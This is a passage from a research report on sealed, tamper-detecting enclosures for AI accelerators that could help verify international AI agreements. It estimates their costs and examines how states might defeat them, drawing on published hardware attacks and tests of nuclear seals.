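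With tray enclosures, the owner could keep the spares outside and replace a whole sealed tray when one of its GPUs failed. Operators already do something similar. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a language model on 480 GPUs, with four spare servers for the 60 in use. When a server failed, a spare replaced it immediately and training restarted from the last saved copy of the model. Lablup's cluster had three spares for 60.

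The disadvantage is that a discarded tray usually contains three working GPUs. If one in ten hardware interruptions permanently disabled a GPU, the 100-megawatt site would have to remove about 540 trays a year, containing about 1,600 working GPUs. Few owners would accept throwing those away, so somebody would eventually have to open the trays.

### Repair under supervision

The parties could allow repairs if an inspector watched. The inspector would check the seal before the technician opened the enclosure, make sure the technician changed only the faulty part, and confirm that the replacement was genuine. The enclosure would then need a new seal, a new mesh or, with radio sensing, a new set of reference readings.

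The workload depends heavily on how many faults need a repair. If every hardware interruption at the Llama 3 rate led to an opening, the 100-megawatt site would have about 15 openings a day, which at two hours each would take about 30 hours of inspector time. If only one in ten did, there would be about three openings every two days, which a small resident team could handle. Harack and colleagues call for research into how much efficiency a data centre would lose if inspectors had to attend all hardware work.

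Supervision would be hardest in the first weeks. At the rate in *SIGMA*, a new site of 40,000 accelerators would have more than 130 disruptions a day. Owners could open the enclosures less often if they ran new machines for several weeks and removed the least reliable ones before sealing the rest. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. Inspectors would have to guard the hall during this trial period, because someone could tamper with the unsealed machines.

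With tray enclosures, a technician could immediately swap a tray with a failed GPU for a sealed spare, without an inspector. The faulty tray would go to a workshop, where inspectors could supervise the sensitive repair work in batches. A rack is too large and expensive to swap whenever one of its 72 GPUs fails, and a chip-level enclosure would not fit existing machines. On present evidence, the tray is therefore the most practical boundary for a first enclosure, provided that the guarantee processors can control the encryption keys and that any switches that process data have their own protection.

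## What would enclosures cost across a data centre?

Nobody appears to have published a price for a secure enclosure around a current AI accelerator, so any estimate for a whole data centre rests on assumptions. With the assumptions below, enclosures that lock the hardware after an alarm would add between 1 and 18 per cent to the price of the accelerators over five years. Enclosures that destroy the hardware could add far more, because every false alarm would be expensive.

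### The few public figures

The start-up TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware that it says prevent even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. Its recruitment notice, which included a post for someone to identify early adopters and set up pilot programmes, gives no price. Another project, listed in the PL Network directory, has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware and raised philanthropic seed funding, but has not announced a price either. HashiCorp gives no price for the ENFORCER, the closest existing product.

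The developers give cost figures only for parts. Mehmet, who gave the talk on detonating GPUs, puts the cost of a detonator at about $9, and the radio chips that Staat and colleagues tested cost less than $5 each. Such parts would cost very little compared with an accelerator. Most of the cost would come from building a wall that fits the machine, testing it and maintaining it for years.

### How much owners might accept

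Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that a flexHEG would become a significant burden if its extra cost exceeded 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary use, 5 per cent if regulations required it, or 20 per cent if there were high-level support. These limits are for a complete flexHEG, so they have to cover the guarantee processor as well as the enclosure.

The dollar value of these percentages depends on the price of the rack. The often-quoted $3 million was for the older GB200, according to Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026). Recent purchase orders for its successor, the GB300, came to just under $5 million. For the Vera Rubin rack, the bank Morgan Stanley estimates $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. Another bank, Bernstein, expects memory prices to push it to $9.1 million, as Zafar reports in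 *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*.

| Rack of 72 GPUs | Price | 1–2% per GPU | 5% per GPU | 20% per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $3 million | $420–$830 | $2,100 | $8,300 |
| GB300 | $5 million | $690–$1,400 | $3,500 | $13,900 |
| Vera Rubin, Morgan Stanley | $7.8 million | $1,100–$2,200 | $5,400 | $21,700 |
| Vera Rubin, Bernstein | $9.1 million | $1,300–$2,500 | $6,300 | $25,300 |

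Petrie and Aarne's design goal is based on the total cost of the data centre, which would make the allowance larger. Bernstein estimates that a complete site costs about $47 billion per gigawatt, including $32 billion for the racks, according to Bu Shuqing (2026), in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Counting the land, buildings and power equipment would therefore raise the allowance in the Bernstein row by nearly half.

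Even 5 per cent is a lot to spend on an enclosure. Data Gravity calculates that the power shelves, cold plates, steel, cabling and assembly of a GB300 rack together make up less than 8 per cent of its price.

### What the price of an HSM shows

The obvious price comparison is with hardware security modules (HSMs). The reseller CDW lists a network-connected model at $38,786 in *Thales SafeNet Luna Network Hardware Security Modules A790*. A related model, the Luna S700, is listed at $30,450 in a public-sector catalogue, *SLED TECH CONTRACT*. Neither is among the level 4 products described earlier, which may cost more. The abstract of a talk archived by TIB, a German science library, promises level 4 security without the level 4 "price tag".

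At $30,000 per compute tray, enclosures would cost $7,500 per GPU, or about 7 per cent of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. But the price of an HSM is a poor guide to what its enclosure costs to make, because the buyer also gets a specialised computer, its software and a certified design, and the manufacturer has to recover its development costs from relatively few sales. The same catalogue lists a Thales key-management appliance that contains no HSM at $49,980, so customers in this market evidently pay a lot for things other than tamper protection.

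Volume production should make an accelerator enclosure cheaper than these prices suggest, but its wall has to let through far more heat and data than an HSM's, which would push the price up. It's unclear which effect would be larger.

### A model for 100,000 accelerators

At Morgan Stanley's price, the racks for a site with 100,000 Rubin GPUs in 25,000 compute trays would cost about $10.8 billion, or $108,000 per GPU. If the racks last five years, the period Data Gravity uses, an idle GPU wastes about $2.50 an hour.

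Each tray has its own enclosure, which locks the tray if it detects tampering. The table includes only the costs that the enclosures add, in millions of dollars over the five years.

| Cost | Low assumption | High assumption | Low ($m) | High ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure and sensors | $3,000 per tray | $30,000 per tray | 75 | 750 |
| Installation | 1 hour per tray at $100 an hour | 10 hours per tray at $100 an hour | 2.5 | 25 |
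| Resealing after repairs | 1,350 repairs a year at $300 | 13,500 repairs a year at $3,000 | 2 | 203 |
| Spare trays | Each repair takes 1 week longer | Each repair takes 4 weeks longer | 11 | 450 |
| Downtime | Each repair idles 4 GPUs for 2 extra hours | Each repair idles 72 GPUs for 4 extra hours | 0.1 | 49 |
| Lost performance | 0.1% | 3% | 11 | 325 |
| False alarms | One per tray every 100 years, idling it for a day | One per tray every 10 years, idling it for a week | 0.3 | 21 |
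| Inspection | 10 inspectors at $300,000 a year each | 100 inspectors at $300,000 a year each | 15 | 150 |
| **Total** | | | **117** | **1,970** |
| **Share of rack price** | | | **1.1%** | **18%** |

Most of these assumptions are guesses, though a few have some basis. The high price for an enclosure is the price of a complete HSM. The low price is about what a manufacturer spends on liquid cooling, which is also precisely made hardware that has to fit the tray. Morgan Stanley, quoted by Data Gravity, puts the cooling inside a Vera Rubin rack at $56,000, or about $3,100 per compute tray. Bernstein's figure for cooling is nearly three times as high.

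The repair numbers come from the hardware interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 training run. The high case assumes that every interruption leads to an enclosure being opened, and the low case assumes that one in ten does. The high figure for lost performance is twice the previous section's estimate of the encryption overhead on a Rubin GPU, to allow for switches that can no longer process the data passing through them.

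The cost of spares depends on how many trays are away for repair at once. In the high case, 13,500 repairs a year with an extra delay of four weeks each would keep about 1,040 more trays out of use at any time. Spares to replace them would cost about $450 million, at $433,000 each. If inspectors could clear repaired trays within a week, the cost would fall to about $110 million.

The enclosure is the largest cost in both cases, but making it cheaply would not be enough to keep the total low. With a $3,000 enclosure and every other assumption at its high value, the total is still about 12 per cent of the price of the racks. Much of that depends on how often technicians need to open a tray, which nobody seems to have measured well. With the enclosure also at its high price, cutting repairs from 13,500 a year to 1,350 would save about $630 million.

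The model also leaves out the switches. If they required enclosures too, the site would need another 12,500, at nine per rack. That would raise the high total to about 22 per cent, which is more than Petrie and Aarne think owners might accept even with high-level support.

Small losses of computing time matter because the hardware is expensive. Data Gravity estimates that an hour of useful work on a GB300 GPU costs $2.56 if the rack is busy 90 per cent of the time, but $3.84 if it is busy only 60 per cent. An operator might therefore prefer an expensive enclosure that rarely interrupts work to a cheap one that often does.

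### When false alarms destroy the hardware

False alarms cost little in the table because a locked tray can be returned to service. If the enclosure destroyed the GPUs instead of locking the tray, each false alarm would destroy $220,000 of chips, even if the rest of the tray survived. This figure assumes four Rubin GPUs per tray at $55,000 each, the price Morgan Stanley expects NVIDIA to charge.

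If each tray had one false alarm every ten years, the site would have 12,500 false alarms in five years and lose $2.75 billion of GPUs. This would raise the total in the high case to about 43 per cent of the price of the racks. At one false alarm per tray every hundred years, the site would still lose $275 million of GPUs, more than twice all the other costs in the low case combined.

These losses would stay below 1 per cent of the price of the racks only if each tray had no more than one false alarm in about 250 years. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take around 750 tray-years of operation without a false alarm. A developer could run 750 sealed trays for a year, but that would tie up more than $300 million of hardware.

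### Existing machines and new designs

An enclosure for existing machines has to fit into the space the original designer left, so its developer may need a different version for each server model. Someone would also have to check every tray for earlier tampering before sealing it. Taking the trays out of service would be comparatively cheap. If each of the 25,000 trays were idle for a day, the lost computing time would be worth about $6 million.

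The tray's age affects the annual cost more. If trays last five years, a $30,000 enclosure fitted to a new tray costs $6,000 per year of use. Fitted to a three-year-old tray, the same enclosure costs $15,000 per year, unless the owner can later move it to another tray.

The kind of protection also affects how much of the machine needs changing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-proof packaging as much more technically challenging than tamper-evident packaging. It also notes that a few standard meters may be enough to measure a data centre's total power use, but measuring each chip precisely may require a redesigned server with a device between every chip and its power supply. The cheapest retrofit would therefore probably be a tamper-evident shell that leaves the electronics inside unchanged.

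In new machines, the manufacturer could make room for the sensors, coolant pipes and connectors from the start and spread the design cost over far more units. NVIDIA expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in a single quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. If these were all full racks at Morgan Stanley's price, they would contain about 46,000 compute trays. A $50 million redesign would add about $1,100 to each tray if NVIDIA recovered the money in one quarter, or $140 if it took two years.

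Protection built into the chip itself could be cheaper still, but only chipmakers could add it, and only to new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security blocks of this kind.

### Who would pay?

An owner has little reason to buy a device meant to stop the owner from cheating, but some owners want protection from other people. A model's weights can be very valuable, and a thief with access to the hardware might be able to copy them. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* describes weaknesses that one of its researchers, Daniel Genkin, found in the protected areas of processors that cloud companies rely on. Cloud customers may also want better protection. VentureBeat advises companies to demand attestation from a provider before signing a contract.

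Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially to protect weights, so their plan gives it lower priority than tamper evidence. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, is less optimistic. It also lists weight theft among the problems this hardware could address, but thinks companies are unlikely to develop it on their own because none has the necessary mix of skills, resources and incentives. The two views are compatible because IFP is discussing the whole verification system, and a company could sell enclosures to AI developers worried about theft without building a guarantee processor.

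Whether such an enclosure is worth buying depends on how likely a physical theft is. Suppose losing a model's weights would cost its developer $1 billion. In the low case, enclosing all 100,000 GPUs costs $117 million, so it pays only if it reduces the chance of theft over five years by about 12 percentage points. That seems a lot to expect, particularly since a thief may be able to hack the software instead. The developer could get a better return by enclosing only the tenth of the site that handles its most valuable models. This would cost about $12 million and would need to reduce the chance of theft by only 1.2 percentage points.

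An agreement needs every accelerator to be protected, because a state could use any unprotected ones for a forbidden training run. Commercial buyers might pay to develop the enclosure and build the first factories, leaving governments to fund or require protection for the remaining 90 per cent of the GPUs. Chipmakers may be willing to contribute if enclosures give them access to more customers. IFP argues that protected chips could make it feasible to export AI hardware widely, and a manufacturer that could otherwise sell nothing to a country might accept a 5 per cent increase in costs.

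Governments would also compare enclosures with cheaper ways to verify an agreement. Cankaya and colleagues propose recording the traffic on every cable into a data centre. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small engineering team, plus a modest sum for parts. That estimate excludes deployment and physical monitoring of the building, but the equipment would go on the site's external cables rather than on 25,000 trays.

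A manufacturer could use the same wall and sensors in enclosures that protect a company's model weights and in enclosures that help verify an agreement. But a company protecting its weights would want to open its own trays, reset the alarms and keep the keys. The version for an agreement would therefore need different arrangements for keys and repairs, and somebody would still have to pay the inspectors.

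## Could an enclosure withstand a state's laboratory?

A well-equipped state could probably break into any enclosure on sale today if it concentrated on a single device. But a forbidden training run needs hundreds or thousands of devices, and the cost of opening that many depends on how much of the work the state has to repeat for each one. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of that cost.

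### A goal from 2024 and a judgement from 2025

Two statements by flexHEG's developers about state attackers seem to conflict. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues asked for chips robust to tampering "even from state-level adversaries". Eight months later, in the technical volume, Petrie and Aarne judged that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, and that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate.

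Petrie and Aarne worked on both documents, so the two statements don't come from opposing groups. The 2024 statement is a requirement for a future device, while the 2025 statement is an assessment of existing products. Both can be right if a future enclosure is much stronger than the ones IBM and Private Machines sell now.

There is little evidence that anyone can build such an enclosure. In 2024 the team was confident that some version of flexHEG was feasible, but wanted more research on whether it could be secure enough without making accelerators much worse value for money. A prototype was then being built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. It was not meant to meet all the security requirements, so it cannot show whether the goal is achievable.

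The 2025 judgement also rests on indirect evidence. Petrie and Aarne infer what states could do from the resources states have, and do not point to a known break-in. They acknowledge that, going by the public literature, the best enclosures are very difficult to get through, and that nobody has publicly broken the current level 4 products. But they think hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, whereas makers of enclosures commonly rely on secrecy, which a state can overcome by dissecting samples or recruiting an employee.

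### What a state brings to the attack

Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with microprobes or laser probing could read a secret key while the chip is using it, even if the key comes from the enclosure wall. These instruments are expensive and few people can operate them, but chipmakers use similar ones to diagnose faulty chips, so a state with a semiconductor industry already has the machines and the staff.

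A state also has plenty of devices to practise on, since the owner of the 100-megawatt site has 10,000 trays. At Morgan Stanley's price, it could ruin 100 of them for about $43 million, or 1 per cent of what the racks cost. If the enclosures gave 1,000 false alarms a year, as assumed earlier, another 100 alarms might not attract much attention.

The attackers would probably outnumber the designers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to data-centre accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years. A state that assigned 200 specialists to defeating the resulting enclosure would put in 10 person-years of work in less than three weeks. The comparison is a little unfair because the designers would build on decades of earlier work, but the attackers could study that work too.

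Insiders can save a state much of this effort. Someone at the manufacturer could leak the layout of the sensor mesh. Petrie and Aarne list theft of the keys that authorise flexHEG devices among the possible attacks. A state that helped design the enclosure might already know of a weakness.

Public evidence of what states do with these advantages is scarce. One example is the ANT catalogue, a leaked US government document describing hardware implants available to US intelligence agencies. *SoK*, a review by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor presented at USENIX Security in 2025, found that ordinary security design could have stopped most of these implants. Hobbyists have built versions of several of them. The catalogue shows that a state will use simple methods against poorly protected targets, but it reveals little about what that state could do to well-protected ones.

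### Cheap attacks on servers without enclosures

In three attacks published in 2025, people who could open a server targeted its trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas of a processor that are supposed to keep data secret even from the machine's owner.

- In Battering RAM, researchers extracted sensitive data from protected cloud servers with a hardware module costing less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where they work.
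- In WireTap, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue extracted keys from the traffic between an Intel processor and an older type of memory, as Underhill (2025), in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, reported.
- In TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to current Intel and AMD servers with newer memory, using less than $1,000 of equipment.

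The price of equipment for spying on a processor's memory traffic had fallen quickly. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, described such an attack in 2020, and Chuang and colleagues cite it for an equipment cost of about $170,000. They cut this by more than 99 per cent by using second-hand instruments, tweezers and simple soldering irons. An estimate of the cost of defeating an enclosure could go out of date just as fast.

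TEE.fail comes close to the forgery in the altered data centre described at the start. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose security status was fully up to date, and could then sign false reports. They also passed NVIDIA's check while running work with no protection, by presenting one computer's NVIDIA attestation as another's.

The manufacturers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both treat them as out of scope, and AMD plans no mitigation. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in current processors. Partial fixes may not last. Battering RAM defeated firmware defences that manufacturers had introduced after an earlier attack by some of the same researchers, according to TU Graz's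 *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

An enclosure would probably have blocked all three attacks as the researchers carried them out. Each one requires somebody to install a device between the processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that this makes machines in closely guarded data centres harder to attack. Under an AI agreement, however, the suspect employs the guards, so the protection has to be on the machine. A server memory module is about 13 centimetres long, and to fit a device of that size an attacker would have to open the enclosure rather than drill a small hole in it. The capacitive cover described earlier detects holes of 0.3 millimetres. The enclosure would need to contain the memory as well as the processor.

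The enclosure would also need strict control of keys. A state could buy the same model of server without an enclosure, extract its key for under $1,000 and sign reports that appear to come from a sealed machine. To prevent this, inspectors would have to accept only keys on a register of enclosed devices, and each device would have to create its key after sealing. Chuang and colleagues describe a similar measure, in which users approve particular processors they know are in secure places.

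None of the attacked servers had an enclosure, so the attacks are little evidence of how strong enclosures are. They do show that current servers are weak once an attacker reaches the hardware, so a state that spent millions on getting through an enclosure might then need only a hobbyist's tools.

### Can better circuit boards replace the enclosure?

Harrison and colleagues argue that designers should start by making the inside of the machine harder to attack. They reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and concluded that sound security architecture, carefully implemented, would have prevented most of them.

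In such an architecture, each chip checks the identity of the chips it communicates with, encrypts what it sends them and verifies the signature on any program before running it. An attacker has to tamper with a chip to get past these checks, and a chip's features are between a hundred and a million times smaller than those on the board. Most of the systems in the review lacked these protections. Some voting machines, for example, ran whatever program was stored in their memory chips.

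The review's main example of success was Microsoft's Xbox One games console, for which Harrison and colleagues knew of no tampering attacks. Such an attack became public in March 2026, more than a decade after the console's release. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that a researcher, Markus Gaasedelen, broke the console's startup protection by disturbing the chip's supply voltage. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*, the attack took between about 100,000 and several million restarts.

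The console held out for more than ten years, which is a good result and longer than the five-year agreement imagined earlier. But Microsoft designed it on the assumption that tampering with a chip would cost more than several video games. A state trying to hide a training run has a much stronger motive, and could assign many people to the problem from the first day.

The Xbox attack also illustrates how an enclosure and a well-designed chip can support each other. Suppose the enclosure erases the keys whenever its voltage sensor detects a disturbance, but the sensor detects only one disturbance in a thousand. An attacker who needs 100,000 attempts would almost certainly be detected before succeeding. But if the attacker has perfected the timing on a copy with no enclosure, so that one attempt in a hundred works, they would succeed before being detected about nine times in ten. The combination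 is strong only while an attacker cannot practise freely, so an agreement would be safer if nobody could obtain the same chip without an enclosure.

Even a well-designed architecture needs an enclosure. Harrison and colleagues accept that a state could realistically attack the chips themselves, and recommend defences at both levels. They also explain that cryptography cannot protect simple analogue signals. This matters for flexHEG because an existing prototype monitors the accelerator by measuring its power use. Power readings carry no signature that the guarantee processor could check, so only physical protection can prevent someone from falsifying them.

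Encryption protects data, but a state that has left an agreement wants the computing power. To keep the state from using it, the accelerator would have to be designed not to work without the guarantee processor. A manufacturer can make that change to the chip or its firmware, but the builder of a separate enclosure cannot.

In their review, Harrison and colleagues found few studies of tamper sensors that measured how small a disturbance a realistic attack causes, and none that comprehensively measured the effects of the environment and of manufacturing variation. Most research teams had tested their own sensors against attacks they chose themselves, so nobody can say which method works best. A designer choosing sensors to keep out a state would have little evidence to guide the choice.

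### What it costs to open thousands of devices

Petrie and Aarne would accept an imperfect enclosure if circumventing it were not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They compare this standard with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they credit with making secret violations less worthwhile without verifying compliance perfectly. The example is not very encouraging, because the convention has no routine inspections and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it.

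The cost of circumvention has two parts:

total cost = R + c × N

R is the research needed to defeat the first device, c is the marginal cost of circumvention (the cost of defeating one more device), and N is the number of devices. A thief who wants a model's weights may need to open only one device, so nearly all of the cost is research. A state that wants unmonitored computing power must defeat many devices, so c matters much more.

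How many trays a state needs depends on which rule it wants to break and how long it can wait. If the Rubin GPUs ran at a third of their peak rate, about 550 trays could reach the illustrative limit of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. All 10,000 trays at the 100-megawatt site would take five days.

To show how the formula works with invented figures, suppose the research costs $100 million. In one case, each tray needs a week on a laboratory bench, which costs $50,000. In the other, the researchers find a flaw that all the trays share, and exploiting it costs only $100 of a technician's time per tray.

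| Trays defeated | Total, laboratory work on each | Per tray | Total, shared flaw | Per tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 550 | $128 million | $232,000 | $100 million | $182,000 |
| 10,000 | $600 million | $60,000 | $101 million | $10,100 |
| 250,000 | $12.6 billion | $50,400 | $125 million | $500 |

Breaking into 550 trays costs nearly the same whether each tray needs laboratory work or all of them share a flaw, because research is most of the cost in both cases. For 250,000 trays, which hold a million GPUs, laboratory work costs about a hundred times as much as exploiting a shared flaw.

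### When every device needs laboratory time

Even with laboratory work on each tray, the total of $600 million, about 14 per cent of what the site's racks cost, would not deter a rich state. Time is a more serious obstacle. With 20 benches, the state would need more than nine years to open 10,000 trays. Research by Epoch AI, cited by Petrie and Aarne, suggests that a generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier AI between 2.7 and 3.9 years after the next one appears. Much of the hardware would therefore be obsolete before the work was finished. Opening all the trays within a year would take about 200 benches, each with trained staff, and an operation of that size is harder to keep secret.

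The same 20 benches could open 550 trays in about six months. So an enclosure that protects well against a huge training run may protect much less well against a run just above a low threshold.

The calculation assumes that every attempt works. Petrie and Aarne list the success rate among the things that determine whether a state can scale up a physical attack, and it matters most if a failed attempt destroys the accelerators. If each attempt costs a, succeeds with probability s and otherwise ruins a tray worth V, the average cost of each usable tray is

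c = (a + (1 − s) × V) / s

If a is $50,000 and V is $433,000, the price of a Vera Rubin tray, the cost is about $104,000 at a success rate of 90 per cent and $533,000 at 50 per cent. The higher cost is more than the price of a new tray, so a state that could buy unsealed trays on the open market would not bother to break into sealed ones.

This suggests that an enclosure only has to cost more to defeat than the state's cheapest other way of getting the same computing power, such as smuggling accelerators or making them secretly. Designers can aim for this target without knowing what a forbidden training run is worth to a government, which nobody can say. Once the enclosure meets this target, strengthening it further would add little unless the parties also closed the other routes.

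### When one secret unlocks every device

A shared flaw lets a state defeat many enclosures quickly and at much lower cost. If a technician needs an hour per tray, 100 technicians working ten hours a day could get through 10,000 trays in ten days. If the flaw is in software that the state can reach over the network, the attack might take only an afternoon.

Flaws of this kind exist in current processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from AMD's Milan generation of server processors, which use it to derive the key that signs their attestations. An enclosure would not have stopped the attack, because the researchers used only software.

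A badly designed verification system can also make a physical attack easy to repeat. TEE.fail requires equipment and access to one machine, but an attacker who extracts a key can then sign false reports for any number of other machines, as long as the verifier accepts any genuine Intel key. If a register tied each key to one sealed tray, a stolen key could falsify only that tray's reports. To hide the work of 10,000 trays, the state would have to break into all of them.

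Designers can keep each additional device expensive to break into by making the devices differ. The IBM module described earlier has a different mesh layout in each unit, so a map of one does not help with the next. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would check one another's results and act by majority vote. If one manufacturer's design had a flaw, the other two processors would outvote the flawed one. However, each additional processor gives somebody another opportunity to sabotage the accelerator.

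Updates help only against flaws that somebody reports. A state that finds a way to disable every guarantee processor has good reason to keep the method secret until it needs it. An agreement could therefore appear to work for years while one party had the means to end it quickly. Money spent on checking the guarantee processor's software might reduce this danger, but a more expensive enclosure wall would not.

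### A state that has nothing to hide

A covert adversary has to open each tray and then make it look untouched, which the team that repaired the capacitive cover did not manage to do. An overt adversary can leave the damage, has no use for the signing keys, and can accept losing some trays, so its marginal cost is lower than a covert adversary's.

Only an enclosure that responds to tampering by ruining the accelerators can stop it, and that response has to be very reliable. The table shows how long the 100-megawatt site would take to reach 10²⁶ operations with the surviving GPUs, again at a third of their peak rate. It assumes that the state can still connect them to one another.

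| GPUs that survive | Number | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40,000 | 5 days |
| 50% | 20,000 | 10 days |
| 10% | 4,000 | 50 days |
| 1% | 400 | 16 months |

The response would have to destroy nearly 99 per cent of the GPUs to delay the run by a year. A state with a million GPUs would still have 10,000 after a 99 per cent loss and could finish the run in about 20 days. The explosive trials described earlier did not demonstrate anything close to that reliability.

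An overt adversary can also prepare in secret during the years when it is complying, by buying samples, doing the research and training its technicians. Once it renounces the agreement, it only has to open the trays. If each tray still needs a week in the laboratory, the other parties have months to respond with sanctions, threats or a faster AI programme of their own, but they have days at most if the state has found a shared flaw.

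Public research cannot settle which of these is more likely. Petrie and Aarne suggest that governments with access to classified work on hardware security may be better able to judge whether an enclosure could stop an openly hostile state. But those governments also run the laboratories whose attacks the enclosure would have to withstand, so the other parties would have little reason to trust their judgment.

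## How would inspectors check the enclosures, and why would both sides trust them?

Inspectors could probably detect large-scale tampering by examining a few hundred randomly chosen enclosures, if they had a complete list to choose from and could recognise tampering. Neither condition is easy to meet. Researchers have defeated every type of seal they have studied closely, and the state under inspection (the host) may have helped to build the enclosure. The host also worries that its rivals may have designed the device to spy on it.

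### Seals and cameras in nuclear inspections

The closest precedent is the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They put seals on nuclear material, important equipment and their own instruments. These seals show that something has been opened but do not prevent it, so they are useful only if somebody inspects them later.

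Nuclear Engineering International describes one common type of seal, a coin-sized device of copper and brass. The inspector closes a loop of stranded wire by snapping a copper cap onto the base. When inspectors are away, cameras and radiation monitors record what happens at the site, according to Georgia Tech.

The IAEA verified 26,000 seals worldwide in 2023. A single data centre with 100,000 Rubin GPUs would have 25,000 compute trays, so checking every enclosure there once a year would take almost as many verifications. Harack and colleagues conclude that inspectors could not examine every AI chip frequently. They would reserve physical inspection for initial site checks, rechecks of hardware after maintenance or on demand, and random visits.

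### How testers defeated every seal

A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent years finding ways to open seals and close or replace them without an inspector noticing. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) reported 132 successful attacks on 94 seal designs. The average attack took 4.3 minutes, and the slowest took more than two hours. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to 289 attacks on 198 designs. Again, every seal failed quickly against low-tech methods that almost anyone could use.

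Johnston (2006), in *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gave figures for 244 designs, including 46 that somebody was using for nuclear safeguards.

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |
| Time to carry it out | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of the first attack | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of each repeat | 62 cents | 5 cents |

Mastering an attack often took much longer than devising it. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, since each extra dollar added only 0.3 seconds to the attack.

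The team mostly judged for itself whether an attack would fool an inspector. Johnston and Garcia explain in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that sponsors would rarely pay for blind tests, in which inspectors do not know which seals were attacked. In one small blind test at a conference on seals, 72 tamper-detection experts tried to identify food and drug packages that a student had opened, and they did no better than guessing.

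The IAEA also worries that people could bypass and repair its seals or counterfeit them, according to DSIAC, a US defence information service. Engineers at Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, have built a prototype that "bruises" when somebody tampers with it. *Color-changing materials could safeguard nuclear material, other valuable substances* (Rappe, 2024) describes a container filled with small pieces of material that turn brown.

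Most of the seals the Los Alamos team attacked were simple tapes, wires, cables and bolts. A sensor mesh around a tray should be much harder to defeat, and the team that repaired the capacitive cover described earlier failed to hide the repair. But a developer in a hurry might start with a sticker across the lid or a switch beneath it. Johnston and Warner, in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, consider either one roughly equivalent to having no tamper detection.

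Johnston thinks the main weakness of ordinary seals is that they store the evidence of a break-in until an inspector arrives. This gives an intruder time to erase the evidence or fit a counterfeit seal that shows none. His team therefore designed seals that start with a secret and erase it when somebody opens the container. An intruder has no evidence to hide, and a counterfeit is useless without the secret. If the secret is four bytes long, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 4.3 billion. Inspectors can also report the secret to their headquarters to prove that they checked the seal.

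An enclosure that loses its key when somebody breaks in works the same way. The approach fails if an intruder can get in without triggering that loss, and Johnston does not report any outside attempts to defeat his team's prototypes.

### Beating one seal and beating hundreds

Johnston writes that about 60 per cent of the Los Alamos team's attacks on seals had simple, cheap countermeasures, often a change in how people fitted or checked the seal, and another 30 per cent had more complicated ones. Beating one seal would also achieve little for a state that wants to train a large model. The state from the previous section needed 550 unmonitored trays to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. Petrie and Aarne therefore ask only that nobody should be able to tamper with a large number of devices undetected.

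The work involved in repeating the attack would not protect the agreement. At the average figures in the table, one person could defeat 550 ordinary seals in about 13 hours, using $340 of supplies. Repetition is dangerous for the attacker only because each altered enclosure is another opportunity for an inspector to notice something. Suppose the attack is so good that an inspector who examines an altered enclosure has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing. If inspectors examine 100 such enclosures, the chance that they notice at least one is

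1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This works only if the attack leaves some trace. For about 15 per cent of their 289 attacks, Johnston and Garcia knew of no technology that could reveal the tampering. Against such an attack, the 5 per cent becomes zero, and examining more enclosures does not help.

### How many enclosures to inspect

Inspectors do not know which enclosures the host has altered, so most of those they examine will be intact. Let f be the fraction that the host has altered, and d the chance that an inspector notices the alteration when examining one of them. Each random inspection then has a chance f × d of revealing tampering, and the chance that n inspections reveal it at least once is

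1 − (1 − f × d)ⁿ

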